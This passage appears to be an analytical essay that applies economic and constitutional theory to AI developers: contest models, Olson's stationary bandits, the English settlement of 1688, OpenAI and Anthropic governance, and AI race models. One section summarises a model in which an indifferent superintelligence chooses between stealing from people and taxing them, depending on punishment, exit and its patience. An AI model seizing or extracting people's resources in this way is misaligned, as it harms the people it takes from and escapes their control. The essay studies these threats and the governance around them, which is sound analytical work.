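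Unlike the contest above, lobbying and lawsuits have a judge, such as a regulator or a court. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model of persuasion, the advantage depends on how easily each side can produce evidence and on what the judge believed beforehand. Suppose the evidence favours one company two to one, but the regulator starts out thinking its opponent is three times as likely to be right. If both spend the same amount, the company's odds are two to three, so it wins 40 percent of the time despite having the better case. Skaperdas and Vaidya expect such bias to matter even more in AI regulation than it has in the past. A company the regulator already favours has less reason to want a fixed rule in place of the regulator's judgment.

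### The paradox of power

In the contest above, the stronger company gets more out of each dollar. A company can also be stronger because it has more dollars, but this can help surprisingly little. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) observes that poorer combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

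Garfinkel and Skaperdas show how this works when two sides choose between producing and fighting, and the winner takes everything both have produced. Suppose a rich company has 120 units of resources and a poor one has 80. Each unit can make one unit of output or one unit of fighting effort, and both companies fight equally well. An extra unit of fighting effort then raises either company's chance of winning by the same amount and reduces its output by one unit, so both put 50 units into fighting. They produce 70 and 30, and each has an even chance of taking the total of 100. If property were secure, they could put everything into production and keep 120 and 80. The lack of rules therefore leaves the rich company worse off by 70 on average, and the poor one by 30.

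The poor company can do as well or better without secure property. If the companies start with 150 and 50, the poor one puts everything into fighting and expects to end up with 50, the same as it would have if property were secure. If they start with 180 and 20, the rich company's expected payoff in the model is 94 and the poor one's is 43, more than twice what the poor company started with. The poor company would then agree to a rule protecting property only if the rich company paid it. The rich company could afford to, because the rule would raise its payoff from 94 to 180 before the payment.

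Being more productive can also put a company at a disadvantage in a conflict. If two companies have equal resources but one is four times as productive, it gives up four times as much output for the same amount of fighting. It therefore fights half as hard as its rival and wins only a third of the time. Similarly, a developer whose engineers could be improving a valuable model gives up more when it assigns them to guard against copying.

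This makes a rich developer look more eager for rules than the first contest did, but the paradox has limits. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that rich and poor need not end up exactly equal when production works differently. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains ground when conflict is decisive enough. In AI, money buys computing power, which makes models better, and a better model may make each dollar of later effort more effective. A rich developer could then have both more dollars and a higher *a*.

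Hirshleifer (1995) argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that a system without any authority above the contestants can last only if extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it dissolves into disorder or a hierarchy. If a small lead in AI decides most contests, unrestricted competition among developers may therefore not last. A company that expects to end up at the top of a resulting hierarchy has less reason to prevent the breakdown than one that expects to end up lower down.

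### Bandits who settle down

Even a company at the top might limit what it takes. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) describes getting this idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, including White Wolf's large roving band. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits, although he was stealing from them too.

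Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything because whatever he leaves will go to someone else. People who expect this produce little, so there is little to steal. A stationary bandit controls one territory and will be back next year, so he takes only part of what people produce and protects them from other thieves. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published in 1996) adds that he gains by making it clear that he will take only a given percentage. Olson calls the ruler's stake in what his subjects produce an "encompassing interest".

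A dominant developer can have the same reason to restrain itself. Suppose the businesses on its platform would produce 100 a year if they expected to keep everything, and one less for each percentage point they expect the developer to take. If they expect it to take 30 percent, they produce 70 and it gets 21. At 50 percent, they produce 50 and it gets 25. At 90 percent, they produce 10 and it gets 9. A developer that plans to stay in business therefore takes 50 percent, even without a rule. This is better for the businesses than losing everything, but it is the most the developer can extract.

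A ruler cares more about the harm he does when he bears more of it himself. Olson calculates that a ruler who collects half of all income will stop raising taxes when the last dollar collected costs society two dollars. A lobby whose members earn 1 percent of a country's income has no reason to stop until the last dollar it gets costs society a hundred. By the same reasoning, a developer that earns a small fee from its customers has little reason to avoid harming them, while one that owns a large share of their businesses has more.

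The developer's restraint also depends on its patience. If businesses expect the developer to take 50 percent, it can surprise them and take all 50 they have produced, but nobody will build on its platform next year. Taking everything is worth 50 once, while taking half is worth 25 every year. The developer holds back if a dollar next year is worth at least 50 cents to it today. Olson notes that a ruler who expects to lose power soon has the incentives of a roving bandit, which he gives as a reason subjects might sincerely wish their king a long life.

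Businesses can't be sure that a developer will stay patient, since its managers may change or it may run short of money. If they fear that it will take 90 percent and it does, it gets 9. If a court holds it to 50 percent, it gets 25, so the rule is worth 16 to it. An autocrat can't get this benefit just by promising restraint because, as Olson points out, he can overrule any judge who tries to enforce the promise. A constitution that gives judges real power can solve this problem, but a company usually doesn't need one because courts already have power over it.

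But a developer that everyone knows to be patient earns 25 without a rule and gains nothing from a cap at 50 percent. A cap at 30 percent would lower its income to 21, even though the businesses would keep 49 instead of 25. So a dominant developer would choose a rule that prevents surprise increases but leaves the rate at its most profitable level.

Powerful people may not behave like this. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Olson recognised that autocrats spend heavily on armies, prestige and conquest, but he thought they would still want the largest possible income to pay for these things. That answer fits a company's managers only if they want money for some purpose. Managers who want above all to build the most powerful model, or to keep others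 from building it, might sacrifice the income that gives them a reason to treat their customers carefully.

### A superintelligence that prefers to tax

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning to an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans. He assumes that the system gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources that people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. He then asks when it would do better by leaving people something than by taking everything, under conditions that give people less and less protection.

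At first, people can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. They will do so if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating the theft. The AI can predict this, so it buys the zinc if the punishment would be harsh enough. If people would lose more by punishing it, the threat isn't credible and the AI steals.

In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The AI never trades because it can always do better by taking. But it can choose between stealing, which takes everything and drives people away, and skimming, which takes little enough that they stay. Let *S* be what it gets from stealing once, *T* what it gets each year from skimming, and *s* what it gets each year after people have fled. Thompson assumes that *S* is greater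 than *T* and *T* is greater than *s*. If δ is the value today of one unit next year, skimming is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is what the AI loses from next year onwards because there is no longer as much to steal, and the right side is what it gains immediately by stealing instead of skimming. The platform example has the same form, with *S* = 50, *T* = 25 and *s* = 0, so the developer holds back if δ is at least one half.

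In the third case, people have nowhere to flee, perhaps because one AI has no serious rivals. The same inequality applies, but now *s* is low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have suggested giving AIs short-term goals to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson therefore warns that this could backfire by making a powerful AI more inclined to steal. He also argues that the AI might commit itself to a fixed tax, a cap on its share or a fair procedure before taking anything, if people would then produce enough extra to cover what it gave up.

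Finally, Thompson supposes that the AI has only one chance to take anything and so has no stake in the future. People then produce only enough to live on, because the AI would steal anything more. The AI can get more zinc by paying in advance, and will if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If trade is worth 10 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 8, the AI will pay when it values a unit on delivery at 0.8 or more of a unit today. When it does pay, people get as much under Thompson's payoffs as they do when they can punish the AI, although he presents this as the bleakest case for them.

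Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted. This conclusion depends heavily on *T* being greater than *s*. Suppose that, after taking over its customers' businesses, the developer in the platform example could earn 20 a year by having its own models run them. It would then hold back only if δ were at least 25/30, or about 0.83. If it could earn 25 or more, it would take over the businesses however patient it was. Thompson argues that even a far superior AI would value human work, because its own computing power would have better uses. But that may not protect people if the AI can build machines to do that work with few resources, or if it values the land they live on more than anything they produce. He suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to limit the damage it causes, but they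 would need to have something it wants.

Thompson's model is about an AI system, so not all of it applies to a company. Punishment is more realistic for a company, because governments can fine it, cut off its power supply or jail its managers. Exit is also realistic while customers can switch between several developers with similar models, although switching may be expensive for a business that has built everything around one model. A developer can also pay in advance by funding a partner before the partner builds anything. This protects only what doesn't exist yet, and the partner may already have data and software worth taking.

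Patience is the part of the argument least certain to apply to AI developers. A company has no natural lifespan, but a rival can displace it. Suppose that the developer in the platform example values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, and that it would earn nothing from its customers if it lost its position. It would then do better to take everything now if its chance of losing that position exceeded about 47 percent a year. Frequent changes at the top of a capability index don't mean that customers leave that quickly. Still, competition gives the developer less reason to protect future income that it may not receive, even as it gives customers somewhere to go. A common rule that slowed the race could therefore lead developers to treat their customers better, even if the rule did not mention customers.

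### Predation by and among developers

Copying a business that depends on the developer is the form of predation closest to Olson's bandits. The developer can see which products built on its models are selling and then offer its own versions. In 2020, the European Commission accused Amazon of doing something similar in its online store by using private data about independent sellers to help its own competing retail business. Amazon disputed the charge, but in 2022 it made a legally binding commitment not to use such data to compete with the sellers, and the Commission closed the case without a fine. The Commission could fine Amazon up to 10 percent of its annual turnover for breaking the commitment. Amazon accepted this rule under threat of a penalty, so the case doesn't show that the company would have gained by adopting it voluntarily earlier.

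Developers can also steal from each other. A model's weights are the most valuable target, because a thief gets the finished product without paying to train it. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. This was a public leak rather than a theft by a rival. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Those secrets did not include model weights but could help a competitor train its own models more cheaply.

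A rival can get part of the benefit without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its model on a better model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. As in the paradox of power, the company that is behind has the most to gain from taking, and the leader has the most to lose. The leader gives up little by accepting a universal ban on theft and distillation, since its rivals have less worth copying. The difficulty is getting the rivals to accept the ban, or to obey it if the leader's courts can't reach them.

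Sabotage is different because it adds nothing to the saboteur's own product. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. He was an insider with no known connection to a competitor, but the case shows that one person can disrupt a training run.

The contest model gives a rough idea of what sabotage could be worth to a competitor. If two companies are equal and one sabotages the other, making its spending a third as effective, *a* rises from 1 to 3. The saboteur's payoff rises from 25 to 56.25, and the victim's falls from 25 to 6.25. If both sabotage each other equally well, the effects cancel and each has wasted what it spent on the attack.

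A company with an advantage of 9 would gain only about 12 from sabotaging its rival in this way, because *a* would rise to 27 and the company's payoff would rise from 81 to 93. If the rival sabotaged it instead, *a* would fall to 3 and the company would lose almost 25. So even a company with little to gain from dividing the prize could want an enforceable ban on sabotage, if its rival could sabotage it.

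## Why rulers have accepted constitutions, and whether companies have the same reasons

A ban on sabotage needs an enforcer, but an enforcer strong enough to stop every company from taking what belongs to others could also take it for itself. Kings and states pose the same problem, and political thinkers have long tried to explain why they have sometimes agreed to obey rules they were strong enough to ignore. A powerful developer might have some of the same reasons.

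### Bargaining from what fighting would bring

The economist James Buchanan began *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) by imagining two people living without law. Each divides their effort between producing goods, stealing the other's and guarding their own. Buchanan called the resulting equilibrium the natural distribution. It can be very unequal, but both people can bargain from it to end the waste of attack and defence.

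Buchanan illustrated this with the payoffs below. The stronger party's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Weaker party respects rights | Weaker party respects none |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger party respects rights | 19, 7 | 3, 11 |
| Stronger party respects none | 22, 1 | 9, 2 |

Without any agreement, the stronger party gets 9 and the weaker one 2. If each respects the other's rights, the stronger party gets 19 and the weaker one 7. The stronger party gains from any agreement that gives it more than 9. It would refuse one that gave it 8 and the weaker party 18, even though the total would still be 26.

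In Buchanan's account, someone who lives better by stealing than by working won't agree to respect property unless the other side first hands something over, as the rich company in the earlier contest would have had to pay the poor one. If the parties are extremely unequal, the agreement may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for slightly more than they could keep under attack. So a constitution isn't necessarily fair just because everyone accepted it.

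The payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma, because the stronger party could get 22 instead of 19 by cheating, and the weaker party 11 instead of 7. Two parties may deter each other by threatening to retaliate, but in a large group one person's theft hardly affects how others behave, so the group needs an enforcer. According to Econlib's summary, the constitutional contract therefore includes a disarmament agreement, a definition of rights, limits on the state that protects them, and rules for making collective decisions. Buchanan admitted that there is no obvious way to constrain the enforcer.

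Later in the book, he argued that an agreement becomes less stable when the parties' relative strength changes. If the stronger party could now get 20 by fighting, it would gain by abandoning an agreement that gives it 19. So a developer that expects to become much stronger may accept fixed terms now and plan to renegotiate.

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people accept general rules more readily when they don't know whom the rules will favour. Suppose one of two AI companies will become dominant and could then gain 30 by taking from the other, which would lose 50 because the taking also destroys some value. If a company has a probability *p* of becoming dominant, its expected payoff without a rule is 30*p* − 50(1 − *p*). Its payoff under a rule against taking is 0, so it prefers the rule if *p* is below 62.5 percent. Both companies will accept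 the rule if each puts its own chance at 50 percent, but both will refuse if each puts it at 70 percent, even though at least one of them must be overestimating.

The leading AI model changes often, which should make such confidence harder to justify. But founders of AI companies are probably more confident than most people, and the agreement depends on what they believe.

### The English Crown and its lenders

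In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. A year later, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that his lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown lowered the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628. Lenders who expected such treatment lent mostly under threat, and the Crown covered its deficits by selling land that had provided about half its income.

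North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this history to explain why a ruler might gain from losing power. A king who wants to borrow again already has some reason to repay, but, like Olson's bandit, he has less reason when he may not survive. He also has less reason when he can find money elsewhere. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and gave him another source of money.

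After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown could no longer legislate alone or dismiss judges who displeased it. It also needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans, so Parliament, where wealthy people were represented, could block a default. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. In 1694 the government set up the Bank of England to handle its borrowing. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent, and it would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying interest.

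North and Weingast call the settlement self-enforcing, meaning that the parties with the power to break it did better by keeping it. Parliament could plausibly threaten to remove another king. It also gave William something he badly wanted, enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. Parliament might have started abusing its power in the same way, but only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it. The courts were independent of both, and the royal administration that had once enforced such seizures no longer existed.

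Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 percent of national output to about 40 percent. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. A payment of £140,000 a year covers the interest on £1 million of debt at 14 percent, or on almost £4.7 million at 3 percent.

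Historians and economists disagree about how much of this the constitution caused. Gregory Clark (1996) examined private returns on capital and found no break at 1688. He concluded that property was probably secure long before, according to *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, an essay on the debate. That undermines the claim that the settlement made private property safe, but the Crown might still have been a bad borrower before then, even if private contracts were reliable.

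Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, challenge the evidence on public debt. They found that British interest rates remained fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and fluctuated with political instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions in European money markets explain part of the fall in British rates. They also found that the risk premium, the extra interest lenders demand for the risk of default, even rose in the decades after 1688. Their claim that the debt stayed low for nearly a century is harder to reconcile with North and Weingast's figures, which put it at roughly a year's national output by 1720.

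Scholars also disagree about which reforms mattered. Gary Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), concludes that the settlement was a real turning point and not just a summary of earlier changes, but he emphasises different reforms from those in North and Weingast's account. David Stasavage argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that giving several bodies a veto makes a promise more credible only under some conditions. The effect depends on which interests control those bodies, what coalitions they form over other issues, and whether the government delegates the management of its debt. A parliament controlled by taxpayers who owned no government debt might have been as willing to default as a king. Similarly, an outside board with a veto over an AI company adds little credibility to the company's promises if its members want what the managers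 want.

Even if North and Weingast are right about the cause, the full benefit took about 40 years to arrive, as the Crown's interest rate fell from 14 percent to 3. An AI company that binds itself may not have that long to earn its partners' trust. But the Crown's borrowing rose almost at once, so lenders were willing to lend much more before they were fully convinced.

### What makes a limit on a ruler hold

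In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast argued that a ruler keeps to limits when subjects can act together against a breach, which is difficult if the ruler harms one group at a time. Suppose a king takes 4 from the merchants. Resistance costs each group 1, and the king falls only if merchants and landowners both resist. The landowners have lost nothing, so they will help only if they fear being next. If standing aside would expose them to a later loss of 4 with probability *q*, they gain by helping when *q* is above 25 percent. If the king gives them 2 of what he took, they would also lose that 2 by resisting, so *q* must be above 75 percent.

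A constitution helps by letting everyone know in advance what counts as a breach. The landowners can then expect the merchants to resist when the king breaks the same rules at the landowners' expense. Without agreed rules, people may disagree about whether he has done anything wrong until it is too late to resist.

A ruler also needs supporters before he has power. Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) studies leaders who recruit followers by promising to reward them after a victory. Suppose a follower gives up 5 to join the fight, the leader has an even chance of winning, and the promised reward is 20. A follower who believes the promise expects to gain 5 by joining, while one who doesn't expects to lose 5. A leader who can cheat his followers one by one after winning will struggle to recruit any. He therefore gains by setting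 up a court or council where followers can learn how he treats each of them and desert him together if he cheats one.

Carles Boix and Milan Svolik (2013) concluded that councils, parties and legislatures let a dictator's allies check whether he is sharing power as agreed, which makes them less likely to rebel over a mistaken suspicion. But these institutions restrain him only while his allies could still overthrow him. This is a serious reason to doubt that a developer's partners will hold it to its promises after it becomes dominant.

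Dominant states have nonetheless accepted some limits. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that the winner of a major war may bind itself because it is at its strongest and expects its lead to shrink. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them. If it joins institutions that give them a voice, they have less reason to resist it, and those institutions may keep favouring the winner after its lead shrinks. His main example is the United States after 1945, when it helped create the United Nations, new financial institutions and NATO.

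Suppose such a state can extract 80 a year while its lead lasts and 40 a year afterwards, but would get 60 every year under shared rules. Over 15 years, it would get 900 with the rules. Without them, it would get 800 if its lead lasted five years and 1,000 if it lasted ten. If it values each year equally, it prefers the rules when it expects its lead to last less than seven and a half years. A developer that expects others to catch up can reason the same way, but one that expects a permanent lead has no future decline to insure against.

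Randall Schweller (2001), another political scientist, criticised Ikenberry's account, doubting that institutions restrain a dominant state. Later American history partly supports him. The United States ended the dollar's convertibility into gold in 1971 without consulting its allies, and it invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. Fear of the Soviet Union may also explain why weaker states accepted American leadership. Still, limits that are not absolute can reassure partners if breaking them would lose the dominant state enough support to make it hesitate.

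### Constitutions for products but not for companies

In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall (2026) applies this history to AI companies. Hall was responding to a document that Anthropic published in January and calls a constitution. In it, Anthropic describes how Claude, its AI model, should behave, and even tells Claude to refuse if the company asks for help in seizing power illegitimately. Hall praises the document's seriousness but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time.

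He compares the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and opposed torture. No institution preserved Frederick's values, and his successors did not have to share them. An AI company's values could likewise change after a takeover, a stock market listing or the appointment of a new chief executive. People in the industry have had this concern for years. Hall quotes a 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI warned Elon Musk against a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to.

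Hall proposes that Anthropic start with an external board of five to seven people who can see safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days pending an independent review, and employees could also trigger the delay by petition. If Anthropic feared falling behind, it could promise to accept outside review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same.

Hall argues that such limits might even give a company a competitive advantage by helping it attract the best researchers and earn the most trust, much as England attracted capital and outcompeted its rivals after 1688. He makes this claim cautiously, and his main evidence is the English case, which is disputed. He also discloses that he advises Meta, a competitor of Anthropic, though he addresses his challenge to every company in the AI race.

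Gilad Abiri (2026) also points out, in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, that Claude's constitution covers the general models but not necessarily those that Anthropic supplies to the military. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The constitution played no part in this dispute, since the limits that Anthropic defended were in its contract. Abiri concludes that only public institutions can settle such questions, however thoughtful a company is.

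### What a developer needs from others, and for how long

The English settlement worked for the Crown because the Crown needed money from lenders who could refuse, and the limits protected them from the default they feared. A developer also needs money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with obligations on this scale depends heavily on people who could stop financing it.

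But investors mainly fear losing their money, so they reward limits that protect it. They have less reason to reward a limit that protects the public, and they may oppose it if it reduces profits or slows the company down. In England, the people who lent the money also benefited from the limits. A rule against cheating shareholders would likewise benefit an AI company's investors, but a rule against releasing a dangerous model probably would not, unless shareholders expected to bear much of the damage.

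Suppliers of chips and electricity are in a similar position. They worry that the developer won't pay, and a deposit can deal with that. They could still enforce limits for somebody else's benefit. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could serve only developers that accept outside supervision. A provider would lose revenue by refusing a customer, so it would need a reason to refuse, such as a law or pressure from its investors.

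Staff are more like the followers in Myerson's model. Researchers may refuse to help build something that could later give one company or person too much power, and they can leave for a competitor, so the developer has a reason to offer them a credible limit on its own conduct. This reason weakens if AI takes over their work. Suppose the developer would lose 100 from a walkout when people do all its research, and proportionally less as AI does more of it. If the developer gains 30 by breaking a promise, the threat of a walkout deters it only while AI does less than 70 percent of the research.

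A developer also needs permission to operate. Governments can deny it building permits, exports or customers, but they might not use this power to make it accept limits. When Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's demand and insisted on limiting what the department could do with Claude, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. Anthropic sued. The government punished a company for insisting on a limit, but that limit applied to the customer's use of Claude, so the case doesn't show that governments would punish a developer for accepting outside control over its own conduct.

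As AI replaces labour, these needs would probably decline at different times, starting with the need for staff. The need for outside capital would fall if the developer earned enough to pay for its own growth. Charles I came close to this in the 1630s, when higher customs duties almost let him govern without calling Parliament. The developer would still need chips and electricity to run its AI, although a very rich developer could buy its suppliers or build its own plants. It would also need the state's permission for as long as the state could enforce its decisions.

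So a developer has most reason to accept limits while it still needs many other people. Hall similarly says that a constitution must be in place before the capability arrives. But the developer's partners can foresee that their bargaining power will decline, so they should put little trust in a limit that only they can enforce and prefer one whose enforcer will still have power later, such as a court.

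### Who can block a decision at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have unusual structures that were supposed to keep profit from deciding everything. The table shows who can block a decision at each company and who can change its structure.

| Structure | Who can block a decision | Who can change the structure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive | The same board, under the supervision of the attorneys general of Delaware and California |
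| OpenAI since October 2025 | The foundation, by replacing directors, and its safety committee, by halting a release | The boards and shareholders, under the supervision of the same officials |
| Anthropic | The company's board, to which a trust elects directors | A large enough majority of shareholders, even without the trustees' consent |

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would cost investors money only if OpenAI became extremely valuable, and they would then have a great deal to gain by removing it.

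On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its main power and dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was returning, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the employees, who could have enforced its decision by staying at work, sided with Altman. They acted together, as Weingast's subjects must to restrain a ruler, but against the body that was supposed to restrain the company. Many also owned a stake in OpenAI and expected a chance to sell shares.

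Investors later wanted a more conventional company. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion but could reduce the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had already proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

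The reorganisation of October 2025 replaced OpenAI's capped profits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The profit cap was removed because it made it harder for OpenAI to raise capital, whereas in England limits on the Crown had made it easier for the Crown to borrow. The nonprofit's control survived at least partly because state officials outside the company could have gone to court over it. But nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board after the reorganisation, so the foundation may rarely disagree with the company.

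Anthropic's board consults the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing its safety policy. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares designed to let them elect more directors over time, up to a majority of the board. They can stop a release only indirectly, by electing directors who would do so.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but the final decision stays with the people who profit from the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on a stock market. Depending on what voting rights the new shares carry, a listing could bring in voting shareholders with no attachment to the trust.

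Someone could therefore overrule the managers at both companies, a protection that Frederick the Great's subjects lacked. But the arrangement is weaker than the English settlement, because the foundation and the trust supply little that the companies need. Parliament could refuse the king money, whereas the trustees could only replace the people who run Anthropic and hope that staff and investors accept the decision.

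### Starting with publication

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that no AI laboratory has described who outside the company can stop anything. OpenAI's safety committee is a partial exception on paper because it belongs to the foundation, but the foundation is hardly an outsider. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say publicly who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. They say a proper answer must name a person, give a date and a measurable number, and describe a power to stop that someone has used or tested, and that a company that has never tested such a power should admit it.

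The paper proposes starting with publication because a company can publish these answers alone, without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. A contract could then give an independent supervisor the power to halt certain training runs and releases. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisor, so that none could stop its pay after a disagreement. Limits that would disadvantage a company acting alone would take effect only after enough others had signed. The last step would be a law, since a laboratory facing a very costly stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country.

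Rosenbacke and colleagues expect customers to reward the first company that can show who checked its AI system and who could have stopped it. A hospital or bank has to defend its decisions to patients and regulators, so it should prefer such a system. The researchers offer no sales data to support this, and they concede that if buyers don't ask for this information, the first company will pay for the arrangements and get nothing back.

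The paper's historical evidence is a collection of 50 older mechanisms, from referees to bank supervisors. It says almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. For example, New York's clearing house was inspecting the banks that belonged to it, and could expel them, before the Federal Reserve existed. But most of the mechanisms in the collection lasted long enough to become well known. Many small first steps may have led to nothing further, and a list like this would leave most of them out. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

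Publishing a rule could help with the problem that Weingast described, even though publication alone does not make the rule binding. If a developer has stated in advance what it must check before training its next model and who can stop the work, staff, customers and officials can all recognise a skipped check as a breach. They might still do nothing, but they could act together without first having to agree on what counts as a breach.

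## Slowing down alone and slowing down under a common rule

A developer that lets outsiders stop its work may fall behind competitors that nobody can stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

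The argument behind this preference is that a catastrophe would ruin a developer along with everyone else, so the developer gains from a rule that makes catastrophe less likely. The argument has four premises: the risk of catastrophe is real, faster development adds to it, the developer would bear some of the loss, and the rule applies to its rivals too. The earlier example of a race between two companies assumed all four, but a developer may doubt any of them. For instance, a developer that thinks the main danger is criminals misusing models already on sale won't expect slower research to help much.

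### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early model of this argument. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins, and its level of precautions is its chance of avoiding disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

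Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, so *e* is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose precautions of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each knows its own capability, or if both know both, the chance rises to 67 percent. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to have a chance of winning, and two teams that know they are close both cut theirs. By this reasoning, a law that made developers disclose their capabilities without limiting their speed could make the race more dangerous. But real developers already follow each other's test scores, so such a law might change little.

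More competitors usually make the race worse. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous.

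Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win. In an invented example, five firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 100 in a disaster. If all five race, the chance of disaster is 60 percent, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.4 × 20 − 60 = −52. If one firm drops out, the chance falls to 55 percent, and that firm's expected payoff is −55. It therefore keeps racing, although it would get 0 if nobody built AGI. A company in this position could sincerely call for a rule against racing while continuing to race.

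### How three labs choose their speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. The model starts with the lab from Gan's study of risk ceilings, which has 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and adds two identical competitors.

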